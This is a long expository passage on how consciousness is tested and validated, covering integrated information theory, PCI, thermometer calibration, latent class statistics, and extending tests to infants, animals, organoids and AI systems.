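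A result can support a theory only if its absence would have counted against the theory at least a little. Suppose a result has a 70% chance of appearing if a theory is true and a 40% chance if its rival is true. If it appears, the odds in favour of the theory rise by a factor of 70/40, or 1.75. If it doesn't, the odds halve, because that outcome had a 30% chance under the theory and a 60% chance under the rival. If the theory's defenders say a failure would only have shown that the electrodes were in the wrong place, they are treating failure as no less likely under their theory than under the rival, so a success wouldn't support the theory either.

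Chis-Ciure applies the index to the third prediction in the table, about areas working in step. The advance plan specified what would count as passing or failing, but not which part of either theory a failure would count against. In his view, a failure of this prediction counts against integrated information theory's claims about the brain, but not its mathematics, provided the data were good enough. He leaves open whether the data were, and researchers have not yet run an experiment planned around the index.

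Likewise, if defenders of integrated information theory can explain PCI's failures by saying it only roughly approximates Φ, they can't count its successes as support for the theory. They also can't use the theory to justify PCI, since they have conceded that PCI may not track Φ. The case for PCI then has to rest on its agreement with reports.

### Two networks with the same answers

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a deeper objection, the unfolding argument. They directed it at theories that tie consciousness to how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the system does. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) discusses its consequences for integrated information theory.

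Two devices each receive three signals, which can be 0 or 1, and report whether the number of 1s is odd. The first has a single unit that updates its running answer after every signal and feeds that answer back to itself. The second has three units in a row, each of which handles one signal and passes the running answer to the next. The second device has no loops, but both devices give the same report for any three signals.

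In general, a network with loops can be unfolded in this way into one without loops that behaves identically for a limited time, though a longer time requires more units. Integrated information theory assigns a Φ of zero to any network without loops, but a network with loops can have a higher value. According to the theory, an unfolded copy of a person's brain would therefore have no consciousness, yet it would give the same reports of experience as the person. Doerig and colleagues conclude that if researchers rely on reports to find out who is conscious, such theories are either false or untestable.

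Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun replied that this argument counts only outward behaviour as evidence, even though researchers also know experience first-hand. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answered that first-person experience cannot rescue such theories. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites their rejoinder.

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel describe a broader problem in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). They argue that if a theory's predictions can vary while the reports stay the same, some possible system will refute it, and if the predictions can never vary independently of the reports, no experiment could refute it. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) replies that the first objection doesn't apply to many theories that define consciousness by what a system does.

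Researchers can still compare PCI with the reports of ordinary adults, because nobody can unfold a living brain. But the argument shows that reports alone cannot settle whether consciousness depends on how a system is wired or on what it does. When those two kinds of theory disagree about someone who cannot report, no experiment on people who can report will decide between them.

### How people came to trust thermometers

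Bayne and colleagues favour the third approach, which is to start with imperfect tests and improve them together with the concept of consciousness. It assumes consciousness is a natural kind, a category like gold or water whose members share an underlying nature that researchers can discover. They compare this approach with the invention of the thermometer, the subject of Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

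Suppose someone fills one thermometer with mercury and another with water, marks 0 on both in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divides the distance between the marks into 100 equal steps. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the water thermometer reads about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, they would need to know the true temperature, which would require a thermometer they already trusted.

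In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass did not always agree. Air thermometers agreed well, even when they held air of different densities. Regnault could therefore prefer air without knowing the true temperature, and the theory of heat later explained why air had worked so well. By then people also trusted thermometers over their own sense of hot and cold.

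Regnault's question is useful for judging tests for consciousness. PCI does fairly well. The original index and the faster version separated the same recordings almost perfectly, and coil position made no significant difference in awake people. Covert command following does badly, since fMRI and EEG seldom identified the same patients, probably because both miss many aware patients rather than because they detect something else.

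Bayne and colleagues propose extending the tests step by step. Researchers would begin with adults who can report their experiences and keep the tests that agree with those reports and with one another. They would then try these tests on fairly similar people, such as sleepers or sedated volunteers, add any new tests that suit this group, and check again how well the tests agree. The results can also change how much researchers trust a test in the original group, as recordings from comatose patients have done for the P3b wave.

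When two tests disagree about a patient, researchers have to decide which is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a quarter of patients are aware, and one patient passes an imagery test but shows no sign of following a story. The imagery test detects 50% of aware patients and the story test 40%, and each correctly rejects 95% of unaware patients. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that this patient is aware is 68%, so the story test has probably missed the patient's awareness. But if the imagery test correctly rejects only 80% of unaware patients, the chance falls to 34%. Bayne and colleagues accept that such starting figures are hard to justify, but think that writing them down at least exposes the assumptions.

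### What clarity ratings measure

Agreement between tests may also mislead. Michel's example is the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which many researchers take a higher clarity rating to mean that the person was more conscious of the image. The rating may instead reflect how blurred the image looked to them. A short-sighted person who takes off their glasses sees a blurred street but is no less conscious of it.

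Many researchers have treated clarity ratings as a sound measure of consciousness because people who give higher ratings also identify images more accurately. Michel thinks the same pattern would appear if ratings and accuracy both depended on how sharp the image was in the visual system. A sharper image is easier to identify and also looks clearer, whether or not the person is more conscious of it, so ratings and accuracy could agree without either measuring consciousness.

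How researchers interpret the rating scale affects which brain signal they regard as the mark of consciousness. In one study, activity at the back of the brain within about 300 milliseconds of an image predicted clarity ratings, and later activity in the prefrontal cortex did not. The researchers concluded that the back of the brain was more likely to produce conscious vision. But if the scale measures clarity, the early signal may only show the brain building a sharp or blurred image, and the person might become conscious of it later. This study therefore doesn't weaken the case for the later signal, though other evidence has.

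Michel argues that researchers need a good theory to interpret their measurements, but need good measurements to develop a good theory. Scientists gradually overcame this problem with thermometers, and consciousness researchers might too. But they would have to vary how conscious someone is of an image while keeping its sharpness constant, and it is not clear how they could know they had succeeded.

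### Where the comparison with thermometers breaks down

Someone who doubts a thermometer can try a different one in the same water. But nobody can feel another person's toothache, so someone who doubts a report of an experience can only ask the same person again or look for signs that researchers linked to consciousness through other reports.

Thermometer makers also had two fixed points, melting ice and boiling water. Awake, talking adults provide a good upper point for consciousness, but a lower one is harder to find. Few people would expect someone with a flat EEG to be experiencing anything. But a flat EEG is so far from the doubtful cases that a test could classify it correctly every time and still be useless for someone in N3 sleep.

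A thermometer can show that someone is wrong to say the water is cold. It is harder to imagine a brain score showing that someone who sincerely reports pain is wrong. But we might reasonably trust a score over the report of someone who wakes and says they experienced nothing, because people forget. Tests can therefore improve on reports of no experience, which most need improvement, much more easily than on reports of experience.

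Consciousness may also have no single underlying nature. Bayne and colleagues concede that it could depend on one thing in people and something else in other beings, and then a method that starts from human reports would miss it in those beings. But they argue that nobody has yet found evidence of this, and that measures of brain complexity have agreed across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. That agreement holds for averages across states, but neither Lempel–Ziv complexity nor PCI could identify who was dreaming within a given state.

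### Two tests and no known answer

Doctors and vets also have to judge tests for diseases that have no perfect reference test. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014) discusses one example, tuberculosis infection that has not yet made the person ill. Statisticians treat the true state as hidden and estimate it from the pattern of results on several imperfect tests.

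Suppose a hospital gives two tests for awareness to 1,000 unresponsive patients. Both tests are positive for 285, only test A for 165, only test B for 115, and neither for 435. Because the four numbers must add up to 1,000, they provide only three independent pieces of information. But there are five unknowns: the share of patients who are aware, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Very different sets of values for these unknowns therefore fit the data exactly.

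| Possible explanation | Patients aware | Test A: sensitivity, specificity | Test B: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests make both kinds of error | 50% | 80%, 90% | 70%, 90% |
| Neither test gives false alarms | 63% | 71%, 100% | 63%, 100% |
| Neither test misses anyone | 24% | 100%, 73% | 100%, 79% |

In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that adding a second group of patients makes it possible to estimate the accuracy of two tests. Each group supplies three pieces of information, and the second group adds only one unknown, the share of its patients who are aware, so there are six pieces of information for six unknowns. Lewis and Torgerson explain the method in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (2012), and add that three tests in a single group also work, with seven pieces of information for seven unknowns.

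Suppose a second hospital tests 1,000 patients and finds 120 positive on both tests, 120 on A alone, 100 on B alone and 660 on neither. The third explanation is now impossible, because it implies that about 275 patients would pass test A even if nobody in this hospital were aware, and only 240 passed. The second explanation also fails. For 240 patients to pass test A, about 337 would have to be aware, and about 152 of them would pass both tests instead of 120. The first explanation fits exactly if 20% of these patients are aware.

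*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the calculation's three assumptions: the two groups have different rates of the condition, each test is equally accurate in both groups, and the tests make their errors independently. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the rates are similar, and that a test's accuracy often depends on the group. For example, a test might well miss newly injured patients at a different rate from patients who have lived with an injury for years.

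The hardest assumption to defend is that the tests' errors are independent. A drowsy patient may fail both a command test and a story test, and a deaf patient will fail both. Allowing for shared errors adds two unknowns, so researchers who give two tests to one group must estimate seven unknowns from three pieces of information. They can make up for the missing information with prior estimates, but Ling and colleagues warn that these may heavily influence the answer.

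Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients taking five tests, 1,000 times for each pattern of shared errors. When the analysis ignored errors that the tests shared, its estimates of accuracy were biased. Treating one imperfect test as perfect also caused substantial bias, and it made the other tests' specificity look at least 10 percentage points too low. They recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure that there are any. Waiting until shared errors show up in the data is risky, because *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* found that the usual checks often miss them, especially in small samples, and most studies of unresponsive patients are small.

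### What the hidden variable is

Even if the method works perfectly, it only sorts patients into two hidden groups. The equations have a second solution in which the groups are swapped and both tests are worse than guessing, so the researcher has to decide which group to call aware.

The equations also cannot show what distinguishes the two groups. Suppose 750 patients in the first hospital were conscious, not 500, but 250 of them could not understand speech. Both tests use spoken instructions, so these 250 would pass only by accident, as often as unconscious patients do. The data would be the same, so we would still estimate that half the patients were aware and that test A detects 80% of them. But test A would have detected 400 of the 500 who understood speech and about 25 of the 250 who did not, or 57% of all the conscious patients.

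The same thing would happen if all the tests depended on some other ability, such as reporting. The hidden variable would then be reportability, and experience that people cannot report would be classed as unconscious without making the fit worse. Adding more tests of the same kind would only make researchers more confident in the mistake.

Doctors can check a test for an infection by growing the bacterium from a blood sample, and vets can check one by examining the animal after slaughter. Consciousness researchers have no such independent check. The best they can do is combine tests that would fail for different reasons, such as a magnetic pulse, which requires no understanding from the person tested, and a spoken command, which requires a great deal.

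### The sceptics

Chalmers accepts that nobody has a consciousness meter, but he does not think research is hopeless. In the passage that Gamez quotes, Chalmers says that researchers interpret a system's behaviour as a sign of experience using principles they adopt before any experiment. One such principle is that if someone says they see red, they probably do. Experiments cannot prove this principle because they already rely on it.

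The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues in *Consciousness as a Scientific Concept* (2012) that the concept of consciousness is not fit for science, partly because different ways of measuring it don't all measure the same thing. Some of the evidence supports her. Clarity ratings, confidence ratings and bets can classify the same trial differently, and low doses of ketamine raise the complexity of ongoing brain activity without detectably changing PCI.

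But disagreement between measurements can also be a reason to divide a concept. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black noticed that melting ice takes in heat while its temperature reading stays the same. Scientists kept the concept of heat but separated it from temperature. Researchers have started to divide consciousness in a similar way, into connected and disconnected consciousness, which a single depth-of-anaesthesia score does not distinguish. Irvine could reply that the new concepts may all turn out to describe attention, memory or responsiveness rather than experience. That would be odd, since a person with toothache plainly has an experience, but it is possible that no measurement will ever isolate it.

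Gamez answers by stating the assumptions openly. He compares the healthy adult brain with the platinum bar that once defined the metre. Nobody could check whether the bar was a metre long, because other lengths were measured against it. In the same way, researchers assume that a normal adult brain is sometimes conscious, that physically identical brains have identical experiences and that reports vary with experience. Gamez also assumes that people could report every conscious state they have during an experiment. These assumptions let research proceed, and its findings are true if the assumptions are.

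Stating the assumptions behind a test is more honest than claiming that the test is valid without qualification, but some assumptions are better than others. Gamez defines a normal brain as one that contains no unusual chemicals that might affect how it works. That excludes volunteers on propofol, xenon or ketamine, who supplied much of the evidence for PCI. Including them requires a further assumption, that people under these drugs could report whatever they experienced. Surgical patients who squeeze a hand on request and later remember nothing show that this assumption is sometimes false.

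## Using the tests on infants, animals, brain tissue and machines

People can try to describe afterwards what they experienced under propofol, but a newborn baby, a rat or a dish of brain cells cannot report any experience, so researchers have to judge them with tests developed on human adults.

### Two gaps between adults and everyone else

Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, give two reasons why such tests may fail outside the group they were developed on. They call one the indicator validity problem. Researchers typically look for something that adults can do with a stimulus they report noticing but not with one they deny noticing, and treat that ability as a marker of consciousness. Because the researchers sorted the stimuli by report, the ability may be linked to reporting rather than to experience.

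Even if the marker is right about adults, it may not show whether a worm has any experience at all, because the experiment compared conscious with unconscious processes inside a conscious person. Browning and Veit use "nonconscious" only for processes in a being that has no experience, and they doubt that the unconscious processes in a human brain are a good model for these. They compare this with looking for the marks of life by studying corpses. Decomposition distinguishes corpses from living bodies, but someone who took it as the mark of not being alive would conclude that rocks are alive.

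The marker could therefore be too generous. A young animal might find food by an innate routine and later come to rely on conscious memories of where it ate. If the routine then disappears, the adult can't find food without consciousness, although other creatures can. The marker could also be too strict. People sometimes drive home and remember nothing of the journey, which suggests that driving doesn't need consciousness, but perhaps they can do this only because they once learnt to drive consciously.

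Even if researchers solved all this, the extrapolation problem would remain. They would still need a reason to think that the marker and the experience go together in other kinds of beings as they do in people. For animals, Browning and Veit base that reason on the similar brains and common ancestors they share with us. The reason is weaker for more distantly related animals and doesn't apply to machines.

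These problems are another reason the tests could agree and all be wrong, since nearly all of them assume that human unconscious processing resembles the absence of consciousness. According to Neuroscience News, a team led by Hakwan Lau, who disputed Phillips's account of blindsight, argues more broadly that many common methods don't clearly separate experience from general information processing.

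### Is a newborn or an octopus closer to us?

Bayne and colleagues propose using the tests first on adults who can report their experiences, then on other humans, such as unresponsive patients, infants and fetuses, and then on animals, artificial intelligence and organoids, which are small clusters of nerve cells grown from stem cells.

The order in which to extend the tests depends on how researchers measure distance from human adults. Bayne and colleagues concede that newborns are closer than adult octopuses by one measure and farther by another. Newborns have human brains and ancestry, but adult octopuses may be ahead of them in what they can do. Bayne and colleagues would like research on consciousness to settle which measure matters, but researchers have to choose an order before they have done that research.

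Brown, Paul and Birch argue in a published reply, *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, that a wide range of animals belongs in the earliest phase. Animals are awake and active, and researchers can give the same tests to many species at several ages, which makes it easier to see which results occur together. Brown and colleagues also object to Bayne and colleagues' table of which tests suit which group. The table rates PCI as potentially usable on AI but not on birds, and covert command following as more promising for AI than for monkeys. Brown and colleagues conclude that the plan would have researchers study AI and coma patients before other animals, and call this a massive misstep.

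That conclusion is not quite fair, because Bayne and colleagues say that AI systems and organoids are further from human adults than any animal closely related to us. The complaint about the table is stronger, since researchers can stimulate a bird's brain and record from it.

It still makes sense to begin with sleepers and sedated volunteers, because they can wake up and describe a dream. Matching results across mice, crows and octopuses might reflect only alertness or general learning ability. Animals could come right after these people, and there seems little reason to test fetuses first.

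### Fetuses and newborns

Newborns don't understand instructions or stories, so they can't be given the strongest tests used on unresponsive patients. Researchers have instead given infants and fetuses the tone-sequence test, which measures whether the brain responds when a group of tones breaks the pattern of earlier groups.

A response is weak evidence that a baby is conscious, because the brains of 10 of 24 sedated, comatose patients also produced one. If all those patients were unconscious, 42% of unconscious brains pass the test. If 60% of conscious babies would pass, which is an invented figure, a response would raise the probability that a baby is conscious from 50% to 59%, and no response would lower it to 41%. The true rate of false passes in babies might be quite different, since the patients had injured adult brains.

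Bayne and colleagues mention that an infant might respond to the tones but fail a test of brain complexity. In such conflicts, they advise asking whether the failed test suited the person. The PCI threshold comes from people who could report their experiences, so a low score in a newborn might reflect unfinished brain connections rather than a lack of experience.

Doctors can also check a test on unresponsive patients by waiting to see who recovers. Bayne and colleagues consider this a reasonable check, but say it is less clear what the equivalent would be for infants. An infant's later development can't confirm the result, because nearly all babies become conscious children whether or not they were conscious when tested, and none can later recall what it was like.

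### Animals under anaesthesia

Complexity scores work fairly well in other mammals, as the rat experiments with propofol and sevoflurane showed. Rat brains have the same general structure as ours, and the drugs affect them in similar ways, so the score probably measures the same property of the cortex in both species.

It is as doubtful in rats as in people whether that property is experience. A rat with a low score might be dreaming, as some lightly sedated volunteers apparently were. Brown and colleagues ask whether PCI tracks experience or only functional states such as coma, sleep and wakefulness. Researchers can wake people and ask what they experienced, but with rats they can only see whether the animal gets up, which is a sign of responsiveness.

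### Animals that learn

Most tests for animals look at behaviour instead. In trace conditioning, the animal hears a tone and, after a short silence, feels a puff of air in its eye. If it learns to blink at the tone, it has connected the tone and the puff across the gap. When experimenters mask the signal so that people don't notice it, people fail to learn the connection. Browning and Veit describe how this led researchers to treat such learning as a sign that an animal was aware of the signal.

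Failing the test is much weaker evidence than passing it. People with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, cannot learn across the gap either, though they are plainly conscious.

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study how consciousness evolved, propose a more demanding marker called unlimited associative learning. To pass, an animal has to learn to treat a new combination of features, such as a particular shape with a particular pattern, as a single thing, link it to a reward or punishment across a delay, and revise the link when the outcome changes. They think that in animals this learning requires the same underlying machinery as consciousness, so an animal that can do it has what it needs to be conscious. They don't claim that the learning is consciousness, or that consciousness requires it. An animal that fails might have the machinery but be too young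 to use it, or have lost the ability.

Brown and colleagues point out that this is a hypothesis that a package of abilities depends on a shared mechanism, rather than a single test. Researchers can test the hypothesis by checking whether the abilities occur together across species. Brown and colleagues also criticize Bayne and colleagues for leaving out nearly all the other tests that animal researchers use. They sort these tests into five groups.

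| What the tests look for | Examples |
|---|---|
| Kinds of learning linked to consciousness in people | Learning across a gap, learning to pursue a goal |
| Feelings that affect choices | Combining emotional and other information in a decision |
| Mental simulation | Trying out options before choosing, memory for particular events, planning |
| Knowing what one knows | Judging one's own accuracy, behaviour that resembles a report |
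| Dream-like sleep | Eye movements, changes of skin colour in sleeping octopuses |

Sleep stage is an unreliable guide to dreaming even in people, so REM-like sleep in an octopus is weak evidence that it dreams.

The most useful experiments may be those that look for unconscious processing in the animal itself. Brown and colleagues note that researchers can combine many of the tests with masking, or with the kind of brain damage that causes blindsight. If monkeys, like people, learned across the gap when they saw the signal clearly but not when a mask hid it, and the hidden signal still affected simpler reactions, they would seem to have the same division between conscious and unconscious processing. This would partly answer Browning and Veit, because researchers would no longer be borrowing the division from humans. A sceptic could reply that the mask only weakens the signal, and that difficult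 learning needs a stronger signal than simple reactions do, whether or not experience is involved.

### Slices, cultures and organoids

Brain tissue in a dish has no behaviour to test, so researchers measure its electrical activity. Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, took cells from the cortex of rat embryos, separated them, and grew them for five to seven weeks on plates of 60 electrodes. The cells reconnected, but without the layered wiring of a real cortex. Without stimulation, they fired in synchronised bursts that resembled the slow waves of deep sleep.

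The researchers then added carbachol, a drug that imitates acetylcholine, one of the chemicals that activate the cortex during waking. Slow activity weakened and the cells fired less in step. A measure of the ongoing activity's complexity rose by about 130% on average across the nine cultures. In a patient, these changes in ongoing activity might have looked like waking up.

Measuring the response to stimulation gave a different result. Before and after adding the drug, the researchers gave 120 electrical pulses at each of two places in every culture and calculated a version of PCI. They compared the change with figures from earlier studies.

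| What researchers tested | What changed | Rise in PCI |
|---|---|---|
| People | From non-REM sleep to waking | About 100% |
| Slices of cortex kept alive in a dish | Activating drugs | About 80% |
| Cultured cells, all nine cultures | Carbachol | 22% |
| Cultured cells, without one unusual culture | Carbachol | 11%, within chance |

In the unusual culture, the drug shrank the response, and the PCI score went up although the patterns did not look more complex. PCI corrects for how many sites respond, so a smaller response can produce a higher score.

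Colombi and colleagues suggest that the drug made individual cells more excitable and their firing noisier, which raised the complexity of the ongoing activity, but that the cells lacked the loops and strong local connections needed for a complex response. In people, psilocybin and low doses of ketamine also raised the complexity of ongoing activity without making the response more complex.

The cortical slices are a harder case for PCI. An activating drug raised their score nearly as much as waking raises a person's, yet few people would say that a slice had woken up. A complex response may be necessary for experience but not sufficient. A high score is still good evidence of consciousness in an unresponsive patient, because that patient's brain produced experience before the injury, but a slice has no such history.

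The absolute scores can't be compared with human scores either. In one culture, PCI rose from 0.22 to 0.35. In a patient, that rise would have crossed Casarotto's threshold of 0.31. Colombi and colleagues warn against comparing their values with human ones, because the techniques and the scale of the recordings differ. They counted the firing of cells near electrodes a fifth of a millimetre apart, whereas the human index estimates currents across the whole cortex. Cultures would need their own threshold, and researchers have no cultures known to be conscious with which to set one.

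*Cerebral organoids* (Lavazza and Massimini, 2018) had already proposed that PCI, which Massimini helped invent, could in principle measure sentience in organoids. Organoids imitate some of the stages by which a real cortex forms, so they might produce more complex responses than Colombi's flat cultures. But they still lack much of a brain's anatomy, vary from one to the next, and often have no cells at their centre.

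Researchers disagree about how urgent the question is. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* describes the debate that followed a 2019 study by Alysson Muotri and colleagues, who compared the electrical activity of organoids with that of babies born early. A resemblance would suggest experience in organoids only if premature babies are conscious, which is uncertain. Undark (2025) describes a bolder 2022 claim by Brett Kagan and colleagues that a single layer of cultured neurons had displayed "sentience". If the word means only that the cells react to signals and adjust, the claim could be true even if the cells feel nothing.

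By contrast, Christopher Wood, a bioethics researcher at Zhejiang University, told Live Science that fear of hype had made scientists too dismissive of the possibility. He and his colleagues expect technical advances to make it a real possibility soon.

In November 2026 Lucia Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene, who defends global workspace theory, proposed an experimental framework for investigating whether brain organoids are conscious. Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, reports that Melloni doesn't believe today's organoids are conscious, but thinks the technology is advancing fast enough that researchers should work out the tests now. She is also calling for an international body to regulate the research. As with PCI in a dish, any result will be only as convincing as the inference from human evidence to organoids.

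### Machines

Machines share neither our ancestry nor our anatomy, so Browning and Veit see no reason to expect markers from human adults to work on them. They think brain signatures would transfer even less well than behavioural tests, because those signatures are specific to one kind of tissue. An engineer could disturb some units of an artificial network and count the patterns that follow, much as researchers do with a brain to calculate PCI. But the score would depend on which units the engineer counted and how long each time step was, and the human threshold would mean no more for the network than it does for rat cells on a plate.

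A machine could pass behavioural tests for consciousness without being conscious. Bayne and colleagues consider command following implausible as evidence of consciousness in AI, because engineers can build a system to follow commands. Ginsburg and Jablonka apply their marker, unlimited associative learning, only to animals that evolved, and accept that a machine could show it without being conscious.

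Every human test of consciousness ultimately rests on people's reports, but reports are much weaker evidence in a system that learnt from human writing. When asked, people with toothache usually say so and people without it usually don't, so their answers are strong evidence. A language model has learnt from enormous numbers of sentences in which people describe pain, colours and dreams, so it could describe toothache fluently whether or not it felt anything. If it is about equally likely to give that description either way, the description is not evidence that it feels pain. A denial is no more informative, since the model could have learnt that from human writing too.

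The proposed AI consciousness test, which Bayne and colleagues include in their list, is meant to make a system's reports useful as evidence again by keeping it away from human descriptions of experience. It applies to a "boxed" system, one that its makers have cut off from outside information. The system passes if it seems to develop ideas about inner experience by itself and use them sensibly. Such a result would be harder to explain away than a chatbot's remarks about its feelings. But the test would be hard to run on a system that learns from text, because ordinary writing is full of words such as "hurt", "saw" and "dreamt", and removing every passage that implies an inner life would leave very little to learn from.
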